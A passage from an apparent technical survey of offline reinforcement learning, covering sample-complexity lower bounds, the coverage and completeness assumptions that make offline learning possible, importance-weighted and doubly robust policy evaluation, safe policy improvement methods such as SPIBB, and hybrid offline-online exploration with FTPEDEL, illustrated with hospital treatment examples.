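In Zanette's hard problems, the logged data leave out the one region that matters. Two other papers prove that the learner fails even when the data have much better coverage and all-policy realizability holds.

*What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (Wang, Foster and Kakade, 2020) shows that evaluating a policy can require on the order of (d/2)^H records, where d is the feature dimension and H is the horizon, even when the log covers every direction in feature space as evenly as possible. Yet by the covariance measure for linear Markov decision processes, n records at a step of such a log would count as at least n/d effective records for every policy.

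With d = 8 and H = 20, the construction has four ordinary states and one special state at each step. The log contains only the ordinary states. The special state's features are half the sum of the four ordinary states' features, so if each ordinary state has value v, linearity gives the special state the value 2v. One action in each ordinary state leads to the next special state, so values double with each step backwards and grow by a factor of about a million over 20 steps.

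The only informative records come from the last step, where each reward is 1 or −1. The average reward there is either exactly 0, in which case the policy's value is 0, or about one in a million, in which case its value is 1. Distinguishing the two cases takes on the order of 4²⁰ records, again about a trillion. Wang and colleagues extend the result to finding a policy by adding a first choice between a guaranteed reward of 0.5 and entering this problem. An interactive learner can find out which option is better in one episode.

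This can't happen in a linear Markov decision process, because the special state's next-state probabilities would have to add up to 2. The construction also has only 100 states, so it could be solved from a log that included all of them. Zanette makes this objection and concludes that the problem is measuring coverage by features.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2021) requires the log to cover individual states. For every policy and every step, the probability of visiting any state-action pair is at most 16 times that pair's share of the log. The learner also knows that the true value function is one of two candidates. To find a good policy, it still needs a number of records that grows at least as fast as S^(1/3), where S is the number of states.

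Their problem works with three steps. The first state offers a safe action that earns 3/8 and a risky one that leads to a middle state. Only some of the many middle states are reachable, and the learner doesn't know which. A reachable one leads either to state X, which pays 1, or to state Y, which pays nothing. An unreachable one leads to Z or Y. The environment has two versions:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
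|---|---|---|
| Share of middle states that are reachable | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance that a reachable state leads to X | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance that an unreachable state leads to Z | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Share of logged middle states followed by X | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Share of logged middle states followed by Z | 3/8 | 3/8 |

The risky action is worth 1/4 in version 1 and 1/2 in version 2, so the safe action is the better choice only in version 1. The log draws middle states evenly from the reachable and unreachable ones, and the proportions are the same in both versions. Some records show the risky action leading to a particular middle state, but they help only if the same state also appears in a record of what happens next, which is rare when there are many states. With 10³⁰ states, the proof rules out reliable learning from 500 million records. An interactive learner can tell the versions apart by taking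 the risky action about 100 times and comparing its average reward with 3/8.

Foster and colleagues call this over-coverage. The problem would be trivial without the records of unreachable states. More kinds of records can therefore make offline learning harder if the learner can't tell which are relevant.

### Assumptions that make offline learning possible

One remedy is to use a function class that satisfies Bellman completeness, the earlier requirement that a step of the backward calculation keeps functions in the class within it. Each step is then an ordinary regression problem whose target lies in the class, and errors no longer multiply as they do in Wang and colleagues' example. With completeness and all-policy coverage, a polynomial number of records is enough to find a good policy.

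Completeness can require a very large function class, though. In Foster and colleagues' problem, a backward step can give the reachable states a value of 1/2 and the unreachable ones 1/6. A complete class would need a separate function for every possible set of reachable states, and the number of such sets is exponential in S.

Another remedy is stronger coverage. If the log covers every state that can follow any state and action, including unreachable ones, realizability of Q⋆ is enough by itself. In the same problem, the log would then include Z, whose reward is 1/3 in version 1 and 1 in version 2, so the learner could tell the two versions apart.

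Both remedies require the log to cover much more than one good policy. *Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Value and Density-Ratio Realizability* (Chen and Jiang, 2022) requires only single-policy coverage but adds two assumptions. The first is that a second class of functions contains the best policy's density ratio, which is the probability that the best policy visits a state and action divided by that pair's share of the log. Weighting the records by this ratio makes the log resemble data collected by the best policy. The second assumption is a value gap, which means that in every state the best action's value exceeds the second-best's by at least Δ.

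For each candidate function f, the algorithm computes the error f(s, a) − r − max f(s′, ·) on every record. It discards candidates whose gap is too small. It also discards those whose average error is far from zero under some weighting in the second class, because the errors of Q⋆ average to zero under any weighting. From the remaining candidates, it selects the function f̂ with the lowest value at the starting state, then chooses the action with the highest f̂ value in each state.

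The gap is needed in the last step. Since Q⋆ survives the test, f̂ can't start above V⋆. And since the errors of f̂ average to zero along the best policy's path,

f̂(start) − V⋆ = Σₕ E[ maxₐ f̂(sₕ, a) − f̂(sₕ, aₕ) ], with the best policy choosing the actions aₕ.

The right side can't be negative and the left can't be positive, so both are zero up to a statistical error η. Each state where f̂ is highest for a different action adds at least Δ to the right side. The expected number of such states on the best policy's path is therefore at most η/Δ. If η = 0.01 and Δ = 0.1, the learned policy differs from the best one in at most 10 percent of episodes. If Δ = 0, f̂ may give a bad action the same value as the best one, and the learner may choose it.

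Even without a gap, f̂(start) is a good estimate of V⋆. Chen and Jiang suggest using it to check whether a given policy is close to optimal, which is what the upper half of a certificate does. But the estimate depends on the assumption that the log covers the best policy. For the ten-arm bandit, where the log contains only arm 1, this means assuming that arm 1 is best.

*On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q⋆-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026) settles an open question by proving that, under single-policy coverage, completeness is not enough without the gap and the density ratio. In the paper's counterexample, the first state offers two actions. One gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2 and leads to state A. The other gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2 + Δ and leads to state B. Each passes through one of many middle states, and the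 log rarely records the same middle state twice. The log contains only one final action, z, which gives a reward of 1 in B and 0 in A. In A, one of two unrecorded actions gives a reward of 1 and the other gives −2.

A learner that knew the right final action in A could earn 1 there as well, so the first two actions differ in value by only Δ. But this learner doesn't know that final action, so it loses about 1 if it ends up in A. To avoid A, it must either detect the small difference in the first rewards, which takes on the order of 1/Δ² records, or find the same middle state twice, which takes about √S records. An interactive learner can try one of the two first actions, finish with z and immediately see where that first action leads.

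The log in this example lets the learner narrow Q⋆ down to a few candidates but doesn't show which action is safe. Liu and colleagues therefore split the difficulty into estimating the value function and making a decision despite the remaining uncertainty. Completeness or density ratios help with the first part, and a value gap helps with the second. These combinations of assumptions have known answers:

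| The class contains | The log covers | Further assumptions | Enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q⋆ | Every possible next state | None | Yes |
| Q^π for every policy | All policies | None | No |
| Q⋆ | All policies | Completeness | Yes |
| Q^π for every policy | The best policy | Completeness | Yes |
| Q⋆, linear class | The best policy | Completeness | Yes |
| Q⋆, general class | The best policy | Completeness | No |
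| Q⋆ | The best policy | Value gap, with completeness or density ratios | Yes |
| Q⋆ | The best policy | Regularisation, with completeness or density ratios | Yes |

Regularisation subtracts a penalty from the reward when the policy departs from a chosen reference policy. The best choice then changes smoothly with the estimated values, so a small error in the estimate of Q⋆ can't cause a sudden switch to a bad action. Liu and colleagues prove that the number of records needed then grows as 1/ε², compared with 1/ε⁴ in earlier work. Their guarantee is for the reward after the penalty, so a policy that does well by that measure may still fall short of the best policy for the original task.

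How a learner applies pessimism also matters. Suppose two candidate value functions remain. The first gives actions x and y the values 1 and 0, and the second gives them 0.49 and 0.51. Chen and Jiang's rule selects the function with the lower maximum, which is the second, and so chooses y. If the first function is true, y is worse than x by 1. A learner that instead picks the action with the higher worst-case value chooses x, which is worse than the best action by at most 0.02.

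### How closely real tasks resemble these examples

A lower bound of this kind shows that a set of assumptions can't guarantee success, but offline learning may still succeed on a particular task. Small changes make some of the examples easy. If a wrong action in the 20-step chain left the learner in place instead of ending the attempt, about 90 percent of random episodes would reach the end within 100 steps. Patients often survive one poor dose, so treatment may be more like this modified chain than the original.

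The behaviour policy matters just as much. In the original chain, people who choose the right action 90 percent of the time complete 12 percent of their attempts, so their log soon contains the whole path. At 50 percent, they complete about one attempt in a million. A hospital log may be closer to the 90 percent case, but the hospital usually can't tell how often its doctors chose the best treatment.

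Foster and colleagues' first example also depends on a log of separate, shuffled records. Hospitals normally keep whole patient histories, and in this example about 100 histories that began with the risky action would reveal its value. Foster and colleagues leave open whether logs of whole episodes avoid their barrier in general. Liu and colleagues extend their counterexample to such logs, but the amount of data needed then has an upper limit that depends on the horizon, the number of states and the gap.

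Foster and colleagues prove a second theorem for logs that actual policies produced. The number of records needed is at least on the order of the smallest of S^(1/3)/(log S)², 2^(C/32) and 2^(1/(1−γ)), where C measures how unevenly the log covers the possible policies. The middle term is 4 at C = 64 and about a million at C = 640, so the bound is weak for logs with good coverage.

Good results on benchmarks don't contradict any of these bounds. Xiao and colleagues found that almost all the data sets behind the promising results came from a noisy version of a near-optimal policy, which they consider an unrealistic way to collect data. Such data cover a good policy almost by design, which favours pessimistic methods. A high score on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the same method will find a good policy from a log in which the recorded behaviour may never have been close to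 one.

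## Weaker claims that logged data can support

A hospital may have enough reason to adopt a new policy if it knows that the policy saves more patients than its doctors do now. It doesn't have to know whether the policy is close to the best possible one. The hospital can often prove the improvement from its logged data, even if the data contain no records of the alternatives that a proof of near-optimality would have to rule out.

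Write π_b for the behaviour policy, and suppose it is still the current policy. An analyst can make four claims, listed here from the most demanding to the least:

- The learned policy π̂ is near-optimal. This takes a lower bound on V(π̂) and an upper bound on the value of every other policy.
- π̂ beats the current policy. Here the only upper bound needed is on V(π_b), which is easy to get because every reward in the log came from π_b.
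- π̂ is worth at least some amount v. A lower bound on V(π̂) is enough.
- Some policy beats the current one. The analyst doesn't have to know which.

The claims don't always follow from one another. A near-optimal policy can be up to ε worse than the current one if the current one is optimal. Showing that a policy's value is at least v proves an improvement only if v is above the current policy's value. But proving an improvement also proves that a better policy exists.

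### Better than the current policy, but perhaps far from the best

Suppose a log has 10,000 choices among three arms, with rewards of 0 or 1. The behaviour policy chose arm 1 (mean reward 0.45) 90 percent of the time and arm 2 (mean reward 0.55) 10 percent of the time. It never tried arm 3. The policy's value is 0.9 × 0.45 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.46.

Take the policy "always arm 2", and suppose that the averages in the log equal the true means. If each bound may fail 2.5 percent of the time, Hoeffding's margin is 0.043 for the 1,000 records of arm 2 and 0.014 for all 10,000 rewards together. Always choosing arm 2 is therefore worth at least 0.507, and the behaviour policy is worth at most 0.474. With 95 percent confidence, the change gains at least 0.033 per choice. (The true gain is 0.09.)

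This proves every claim on the list except near-optimality. Arm 3's mean could be as high as 1, so the certificate for arm 2 is 1 − 0.507 = 0.493. More records from the same behaviour policy would bring the proven gain close to 0.09, but the certificate would never fall below 0.45. If arm 3's mean is 0.95, arm 2 is 0.4 worse than the best arm but still better than the behaviour policy. The proof of improvement doesn't depend on arm 3 because neither policy uses it.

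### Finding an improvement and knowing that one exists

Bastani and colleagues compare three tasks: finding an optimal policy, finding an improving one, and deciding whether an improving one exists. Their model has k equally common types of patient and two treatments, 0 and 1. The log has n outcomes for each treatment in each type, with normally distributed noise of known variance. Because the log covers both treatments for every type, any difference between the tasks comes from noise alone.

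A policy is "improving" here if it beats both giving everyone treatment 0 and giving everyone treatment 1, whatever the doctors in the log did. It may leave some types undecided, and those types get the uniform treatment it is being compared with. An improving policy therefore exists exactly when treatment 1 is better for some types and treatment 0 for others.

As before, a valid algorithm gives a wrong answer with probability at most δ and may abstain. Bastani and colleagues distinguish between abstaining and claiming that no improving policy exists, which needs evidence like any other claim.

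The tasks can be ordered by reductions, which turn a correct answer to one problem into a correct answer to another without more data. An optimal policy is also an improving policy, unless it treats everyone alike, in which case no improving policy exists. A correct answer to the problem of finding an improving policy is either such a policy or the claim that there is none, so it also settles whether one exists. Deciding existence is therefore no harder than finding an improvement, which is no harder than finding an optimal policy.

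The first reduction doesn't account for ties. Suppose treatment 1 helps every type but one and has no effect on that one. A policy that withholds it from that type is optimal, but it doesn't beat treating everyone. The ordering still holds, because that policy would be wrong if the effect on that type were tiny and positive, so a valid algorithm could return it with probability at most δ in that case. The data hardly change as the effect shrinks to zero, so the same bound applies to the tie.

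Logged data can be enough to find an improving policy even when no amount is enough to find an optimal one. Suppose there are ten types, and treatment 1 raises the outcome by 0.2 in one type, lowers it by 0.2 in another and has no effect in the other eight. If outcomes have standard deviation 0.5 and δ = 0.05, the bound implies that 600 records of each treatment in each type are enough to find an improving policy. No number of records is enough to find an optimal policy, because a valid algorithm can't distinguish a zero effect from a very small positive or negative one, so it must nearly always abstain. This impossibility arises only because the policy must be exactly optimal. If it could fall short of optimal by up to ε, mistakes about tiny effects would not matter.

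It is less clear whether existence is easier to establish than improvement. Weak evidence can add up over many types. Suppose we have one outcome per treatment for each of 1,000 types, and treatment 1 helps half the types and harms the other half, each by one standard error of the estimated effect. Bastani and colleagues' existence test measures each estimated effect in standard errors, sets negative estimates to zero, and averages the squares over all types. If no type gained, this average would exceed 0.70 at most 2.5 percent of the time. In this example the average is about 1.0, and so is the corresponding average for negative estimates, so we can conclude that some types gain and others lose. But their algorithm for finding an improving policy looks for individual types whose estimates are at least 4.6 standard errors from zero, and it would abstain more than 99 percent of the time.

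They prove such a gap only for monotone algorithms. If a monotone algorithm gives treatment 1 to one type, it also gives it to every type with a higher estimated effect relative to its noise. In their example, when the number of types k is large, one record of each treatment per type is enough to show that an improving policy exists. To find one, a monotone algorithm needs a number of records per type that grows as a power of k. The exponent is below 1/16, so even 10¹⁶ types would raise the requirement only about tenfold.

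The result depends heavily on monotonicity. In the same example, the types that gain all share a noise level that no other type has. An algorithm could average the estimates within each group of types that share a noise level, treat the groups that clearly gain, withhold treatment from those that clearly lose, and leave the rest undecided. This algorithm is valid, and for large k it also needs only one record of each treatment per type. The theorem therefore leaves open whether the two problems differ for algorithms in general.

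Even so, knowing only whether an improvement exists can be useful. If a log shows that some patients would do better on a different treatment but not which ones, the hospital has a reason to pay for a trial or to record more about each patient.

### Reweighting the log

Claims about a particular policy require off-policy evaluation. For arm 2 this only took an average, but over several steps a policy may produce histories that are rare in the log. Importance weighting corrects for this by giving each recorded history the weight

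w = [ π(a₁|s₁)/π_b(a₁|s₁) ] × … × [ π(a_H|s_H)/π_b(a_H|s_H) ],

where π(a|s) is the probability that π takes action a in state s. If Rᵢ is the total reward of history i, the estimate from n histories is

V̂(π) = (w₁R₁ + … + wₙRₙ)/n.

A history that is twice as likely under π as under π_b counts double. The probabilities of the next states are the same under both policies and cancel in the ratio, so the method doesn't need a model of the environment, or even a state that makes the process Markov. But π_b must give some probability to every action that π might take. If it doesn't, and rewards can't be negative, the estimate is too low on average. A lower bound computed from that estimate remains valid, but may be too low to prove an improvement.

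In the three-arm example, each record of arm 2 has weight 1/0.1 = 10 and each record of arm 1 has weight 0. The estimate for arm 2 is still 0.55, but the bounds are looser. *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) explains that such bounds depend either on the largest possible weight or on the average squared weight, and associates the first kind with Hoeffding's bound. Hoeffding's bound now applies to numbers between 0 and 10, and it gives a margin of 0.136 and a lower bound of 0.414.

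Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, proposed a bound better suited to weighted rewards. Write Xᵢ for the weighted reward wᵢRᵢ, and replace any value above a cap c by c. If X̄ is the average after capping and s² the sample variance, the lower bound is

X̄ − √( 2s²·ln(2/δ)/n ) − 7c·ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)).

Capping can only lower the average, so the bound remains valid. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that the analyst must choose c without looking at the evaluation records. With c = 10 and δ = 0.025, the bound for arm 2 is 0.472, just below the 0.474 needed to prove an improvement.

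The plain average of arm 2's rewards gave 0.507 from the same log. It does better because importance weighting counts each of the 9,000 records of arm 1 as a zero, so the importance-weighted estimate also varies with how often the behaviour policy happened to pick arm 2. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n, which here equals the plain average. In general, weighted importance sampling has a small bias, so bounds for unbiased averages don't apply to it directly.

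### Why long histories are hard to reweight

Suppose π always takes the same action in a given state, and the behaviour policy takes that action with probability 0.9. Over ten steps, about 35 percent of the records (0.9¹⁰) match π at every step. Each of these gets a weight of about 2.9, and the rest get 0. If the probability is 0.1 instead, only about one record in 10¹⁰ matches π at every step.

A log of a million records would then almost certainly contain no match, and the estimate would be 0. About one such log in 10,000 would contain a match. That match would have a weight of ten billion, so the estimate would be 10,000 times the reward in that record. The method is unbiased only because these rare, very high estimates balance the zeros.

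If every patient in the sepsis study by Gottesman and colleagues had 20 decisions, an agreement rate of 0.9 per decision would leave about 2,300 usable histories, and a rate of 0.5 would probably leave none.

Jiang and Xie show that the error bound is proportional to √(C^H/n), where C is the largest ratio of π's probability for an action to the behaviour policy's. The exponential growth in H is harmless only if C is very close to 1. For example, if π raises no action's probability by more than a tenth, the weights over ten steps stay below 2.6. Importance weighting can therefore support claims about small changes to a long treatment much more easily than claims about a new treatment.

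Some of this difficulty comes from the method, not the data. Jiang and Xie give the example of an environment with one state and two actions, where the behaviour policy picks between the actions at random. In 1,000 histories of ten steps, only about one uses a given action throughout, yet the log contains about 5,000 records of that action. Averaging the rewards in those records would give an accurate estimate.

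### Models and doubly robust estimates

A model-based estimate uses those records by breaking the histories into single steps. Yin and colleagues estimate the average reward and the next-state probabilities for each state-action pair from the records of that pair. They start with the observed mix of first states, apply π's choices and the estimated probabilities one step at a time, and add up the expected rewards. This can combine the first day of one patient's treatment with the second day of another's. When there are few states and the policy is fixed in advance, the number of histories needed grows only with the square of the horizon.

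Combining different patients' histories requires a state that makes the process Markov. If two patients in the same recorded state differ in a way that affects what happens next, combining their histories can give the wrong value, however large the log is.

Exact model-based bounds need a lot of data. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) proposes approximate bounds that use the bootstrap. The method resamples the log many times, fits a model to each sample and measures how much the estimated value varies. This captures the uncertainty due to limited data, but it can miss errors that all the fitted models share, such as those caused by a state that omits an important variable.

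Doubly robust estimates combine a model with importance weighting. For a single decision in state s, let ĝ(s, a) be the model's prediction of the reward and p̂(a|s) the estimated probability that the behaviour policy takes action a. Each record contributes

ĝ(s, π(s)) + [ 1/p̂(a|s) if a = π(s), otherwise 0 ] · ( r − ĝ(s, a) ).

The second part uses the records that agree with π to correct the model's prediction. Suppose the model in the three-arm example predicts 0.50 for arm 2 when the true value is 0.55, and the analyst estimates arm 2's probability in the log as 0.125 when it is really 0.10. The model alone is off by 0.05. Importance weighting alone gives 0.55 × 0.10/0.125 = 0.44, which is off by 0.11. The doubly robust estimate is 0.50 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.54, which is off by 0.01.

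The two ingredients' errors multiply, so the estimate is right on average if either ingredient is correct. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2025) points out that when each error shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/4), their product shrinks as fast as ordinary sampling error. If both ingredients are badly wrong, combining them offers no protection.

### Testing a policy before returning it

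*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) presents an algorithm that learns a policy from recorded histories and returns it only if a lower bound on its value is at least a minimum v. The user chooses v and the bound's failure rate δ. The algorithm searches a fifth of the histories for a promising policy, then uses the other four-fifths to compute the bound. If the bound is below v, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found".

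Three methods can compute the bound. The capped inequality above requires no false assumptions but is conservative. Student's t-test treats the average weighted reward as normally distributed, and the bootstrap estimates its distribution by resampling. In a simulation with skewed data and an allowed error rate of 5 percent, the inequality's bound was never wrong in 100,000 trials at any sample size. The bootstrap's bound was wrong about 5 percent of the time, as intended, but its error rate is not guaranteed to stay below that level on other data.

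More conservative methods need more data. On Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which a car with a weak engine has to rock its way out of a valley, the inequality produced a safe improvement from 900 histories. Limiting how far the candidate could depart from the initial policy reduced this to 400. A version that used the bootstrap and kept collecting data improved the policy after as few as 50. Fewer than 0.6 percent of the policies accepted on this problem were worse than v.

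In these experiments, v was an estimate of the initial policy's value. δ doesn't cover the error in that estimate, so proving an improvement also requires an upper bound on the current policy's value, such as the 0.474 in the three-arm example.

The split keeps the test records out of the search, so the algorithm doesn't need margins wide enough to cover every candidate. But wider margins may waste less data. In the three-arm example, an analyst who picked arm 2 because its average was higher could widen the margins to cover both recorded arms. Arm 2's lower bound would then be 0.505 and the behaviour policy's upper bound 0.474. Testing on four-fifths of the log instead would give 0.502 and 0.475, so either method would prove the improvement.

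Repeated rounds raise the risk of accepting a bad policy, even if each round uses new test data. The 2015 paper stated that the chance of doing so at least once over k rounds was at most 2δ. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, corrected this to kδ. For ten rounds with δ = 0.05, the corrected bound is 50 percent instead of 10 percent.

### Changing only what the log covers well

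Testing a new policy as a whole can waste good evidence. The log may clearly favour a new dose in common cases, but the policy can still fail because of what it does in rare ones. It is safer to keep the current policy in cases where the log has few records.

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) does this with a minimum number of records, N_min. Its algorithm, SPIBB, copies the behaviour policy's probability for every state-action pair with fewer than N_min records. In each state, it gives the remaining probability to the action with the highest estimated value among those with enough records. Suppose doctors give drug A to 70 percent of patients in some state, B to 20 percent and C to 10 percent, and only C has too few records. If B has a higher estimated value than A, the new policy gives B to 90 percent of patients and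 still gives C to 10 percent.

The method keeps giving treatment C even if the few patients who received it did badly, because so few records aren't enough evidence that C is worse. Laroche and colleagues also tested a variant that may give rarely recorded actions less often than the doctors did. This variant lacks the formal guarantee, but it was even safer in their experiments.

SPIBB's guarantee is that with probability at least 1 − δ the new policy is at most ζ worse than the behaviour policy, where

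ζ = (4V_max/(1 − γ)) · √( (2/N_min)·ln(2·S·A·2^S/δ) ) − (estimated gain).

V_max is a limit on the size of the total reward, and γ is the discount factor. The bound proves an improvement only if the estimated gain is larger than the first term.

That term is very large in realistic problems. For ICU-Sepsis, which has 713 states and 25 treatments, reducing it to 0.05 with V_max = 1, γ = 0.95 and δ = 0.05 requires about 2.6 billion records of each state-treatment pair that the policy may change. *More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) derives a bound that grows with the logarithm of the number of states rather than the number itself, which reduces the records needed to about 126 million per pair.

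In *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025) pool records from different states and actions that are known to share probabilities, for example because the same robot part can fail in several positions. Combined with further steps that discard actions the best policy would never take, this reduced the data needed by several orders of magnitude in their tests. They also note that users normally set N_min by hand instead of using the number the theory requires. The resulting policy may still be good, but the guarantee is only as strong as the ζ that follows from the chosen N_min.

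Experiments comparing these methods therefore provide little evidence about their guarantees. Laroche and colleagues found that SPIBB did better than its competitors both on average and in the worst 1 percent of runs. But Thomas and colleagues' method did best in this comparison when δ was 0.9, which allows it to accept a bad policy up to nine times out of ten.

For single decisions, Sawarni and colleagues let the policy abstain for individual patients. Their algorithm uses half of the data to find policies that appear nearly best, and considers abstaining where those policies disagree. It then uses the other half to choose among the resulting policies. When the chosen policy abstains, a hospital can continue the patient's current treatment.

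A policy can improve average reward and still cause serious harm in particular situations. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) addresses this problem separately by combining safe improvement with a "shield", which uses the log and a list of unsafe states to restrict the policy to actions that are safe with high probability. In the paper's experiments, adding the shield also improved average performance, particularly when data were scarce.

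### What each claim assumes

All these claims can be false if their assumptions fail, and some failures are easier to notice than others.

| Assumption | What depends on it | How a failure may show |
|---|---|---|
| The environment is the same as when the log was made | All four claims | The current policy's average reward changes over time |
| No unrecorded factor influenced both actions and outcomes | Any claim about a policy other than the current one | Usually only in a randomised trial |
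| The behaviour policy's probabilities are correct | Importance weighting | The weights don't average about 1 |
| The recorded state makes the process Markov | Model-based estimates and SPIBB | The model gives the wrong value for the current policy |
| The test allows for how the analyst chose the policy | Improvement and minimum value | The estimated value drops on fresh records |
| Untried actions can't earn more than an assumed limit | Near-optimality | Someone tries one and it earns more |

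Weights can also average far from 1 when the probabilities are correct but matching histories are too rare. In the ten-step example with an agreement rate of 0.1, the average weight is 0 in nearly every log. From that average, the analyst can tell that the estimated value of 0 is not evidence that the policy is bad. When coverage is poor, Steier recommends reporting an interval for the policy's value and waiting for more data before deploying it.

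None of these checks reliably detects a hidden confounder. In the earlier example, where doctors gave the better treatment mostly to severely ill patients, the weights would average 1 and the estimates would agree on new records from the same hospital. The log would appear to prove that giving everyone treatment A would raise the survival rate above the current 74.75 percent, when doing so would lower it.

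## Collecting the missing evidence by interaction

A learner that is allowed to run new episodes can answer questions that it could not answer from its log alone. The simplest experiment is to run the learned policy and average the rewards. This measures the policy's value, but not how much better another policy might be.

### Running the policy

Suppose that the total reward of an episode lies between 0 and 1, as it does when the only reward is 1 for survival. By Hoeffding's bound, the average reward is within ε = 0.05 of the policy's value with probability 95 percent after

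n = ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) = ln(40)/0.005 ≈ 738

episodes. The numbers of states, actions and steps don't appear in this formula, because each episode contributes only one number, its total reward. The test doesn't need a Markov state or the behaviour policy's probabilities. Hidden confounders can't distort it either, provided that the patients in the test resemble those the policy will treat later.

In the earlier example with a hidden confounder, the log seemed to show that treatment A saves 86 percent of patients, when it really saves 70 percent. If 738 patients received A and 70 percent survived, the hospital could conclude that A's survival rate is between 65 and 75 percent. That rules out 86 percent, but it doesn't quite prove that A is worse than current practice, which saves 74.75 percent. Narrowing the margin to one percentage point would take 18,445 patients. About 35 more of the 738 patients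 would die than under current practice, so a hospital would want to check the results along the way and stop early, which requires slightly wider margins.

The analyst has to choose the policy before the test. To compare ten policies, the analyst can treat them as the arms of a bandit, and 1,199 episodes of each are again enough to find one within 0.1 of the best. Testing each policy separately is impractical in a longer problem such as the 20-step chain, which has 1.1 trillion policies, so a learner there has to use each record to evaluate many policies at once.

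No matter how long the test runs, it provides no evidence about actions the policy never takes. This is why the certificate in the ten-arm bandit was still 0.417 after 10,000 pulls of arm 1.

### Checking a proposed policy

Deciding whether a given policy π̂ is near-optimal takes about as much data as finding a policy and proving that it is near-optimal. In the ten-arm bandit, a learner checking arm 1 must accept it, but would have to reject it if arm 2's mean were just above 0.65. The earlier lower bound of 26 pulls for each untried arm therefore applies here too.

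Wagenmaker and Pacchiano prove an upper bound for this task in their Corollary 2. It has nearly the same form as their bound for finding a policy, and π̂ may come from the same log that the learner uses for the check. The main difference is that the tolerance ε becomes

max( ε, V⋆ − V(π̂) ),

so it takes less data to reject a poor candidate. The learner doesn't need to know the shortfall in advance.

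The corollary is too strong as stated, because it guarantees a correct answer even when the shortfall is very close to ε. With data that give an accuracy of about 0.05, no test can reliably distinguish a shortfall of 0.05 from one of 0.0501. The result becomes plausible if the algorithm is allowed to give either answer when the shortfall is between, say, ε and 2ε.

### How many episodes are missing

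Wagenmaker and Pacchiano treat the log as free and count only the new episodes. They work with linear Markov decision processes, where φₕ(π) is policy π's average feature vector at step h and the covariance matrix Λₕ describes the log. Let M be the matrix that one episode of exploration adds on average. It depends on how the learner explores, and T episodes add T·M. Their offline-to-online concentrability coefficient measures how well the old and new records together would cover the policies:

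Cₕ(T) = min_M max_π φₕ(π)ᵀ (Λₕ + T·M)⁻¹ φₕ(π) / max( V⋆ − V(π), ε )².

The minimum is over all ways of exploring, and the maximum is over the set Π of candidate policies. As in condition 5.1, clearly bad policies need less coverage. The number of missing episodes at step h is then

Tₕ(β) = the smallest T for which Cₕ(T) ≤ 1/β.

If the log already satisfies condition 5.1, this number is 0.

In a bandit, the formula adds up the missing records:

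T(β) = Σₐ max( 0, β/max(gap of a, ε)² − N(a) ).

For ε = 0.05, the earlier bandit with means 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3 needed 4,000 records of the first arm, 1,000 of the second and 63 of the third. If the log has 4,000, 200 and 0 records, the learner has to pull the second arm 800 times and the third arm 63 times, for a total of 863. Without the log, it would need 5,063 pulls.

In a longer problem, the learner has to reach a state before it can collect records there. If no policy reaches a state in more than a tenth of episodes, each record from it takes at least ten episodes on average. But errors in that state have at most a tenth of the effect on any policy's value, so a hundredth as many records are enough. The learner therefore needs about a tenth as many episodes for this state as for one it can reach every time.

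Theorem 1 of Wagenmaker and Pacchiano shows that this count can't be improved much in the worst case. For every log size and every ε, there is a class of environments and a log of that size for which any algorithm must run at least

T₁(c·d·H) + … + T_H(c·d·H)

new episodes in some environment of the class, where c is a constant. The log in this construction covers all feature directions about equally well, so the problem can arise even without an obvious hole in the log.

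Theorem 2 gives a matching upper bound, apart from factors of H and a second term. An algorithm called FTPEDEL returns an ε-optimal policy with probability at least 1 − δ after at most about

log(1/ε) · [ T₁(β) + … + T_H(β) ] + C/ε^(8/5)

new episodes. Here β is d·H⁵ times logarithmic terms, plus a constant times H⁴·ln(1/δ), and C is a polynomial in d, H and other properties of the problem. By Corollary 1, the total is never more than about

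d·H⁵·(d·H + ln(1/δ))/ε² + C/ε^(8/5),

however poor the log is. This is close to the bound for PEDEL, the purely online algorithm on which FTPEDEL is based.

A log with poor coverage therefore does almost no harm, but a misleading log can cause errors because FTPEDEL pools old and new records and assumes that rewards and next states follow the same distribution in both. In the example with the hidden confounder, the log has so many records of both treatments that the algorithm would explore almost nothing and return treatment A. Testing A on 738 new patients, without pooling their results with the log, would reveal the error.

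### How FTPEDEL explores

FTPEDEL starts with every policy in Π as a candidate and a tolerance t of 1/2. Each round has five steps:

1. Taking the steps of the episode in order, it runs new episodes until every remaining policy has at least β/t² effective records at that step, counting the log. It directs this exploration towards states and actions that the remaining policies visit and the log covers poorly.
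2. It estimates where each policy goes. The starting state is fixed, so each policy's features at the first step are known. The recorded next states then give an estimate of its average features at the second step, and so on to the end.
3. It estimates the rewards from the records and combines them with the average features to get a value for each policy.
4. It discards every policy whose estimated value is more than 2t below the highest.
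5. It halves t and begins the next round.

The algorithm stops when only one policy is left or when it has finished a round with t ≤ ε/4. It then returns any remaining policy.

This works because, with high probability, every estimate is within t of the true value. The best policy's estimate is then at least V⋆ − t, and no estimate is above V⋆ + t, so the algorithm never discards the best policy. A surviving policy has an estimate of at least V⋆ − 3t and a true value of at least V⋆ − 4t. When t is ε/4 or less, every survivor is ε-optimal. For ε = 0.05, this takes at most seven rounds.

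The offline version of the algorithm abstains if the log covers a remaining policy too poorly, whereas FTPEDEL collects the missing records.

### A problem that needs both kinds of data

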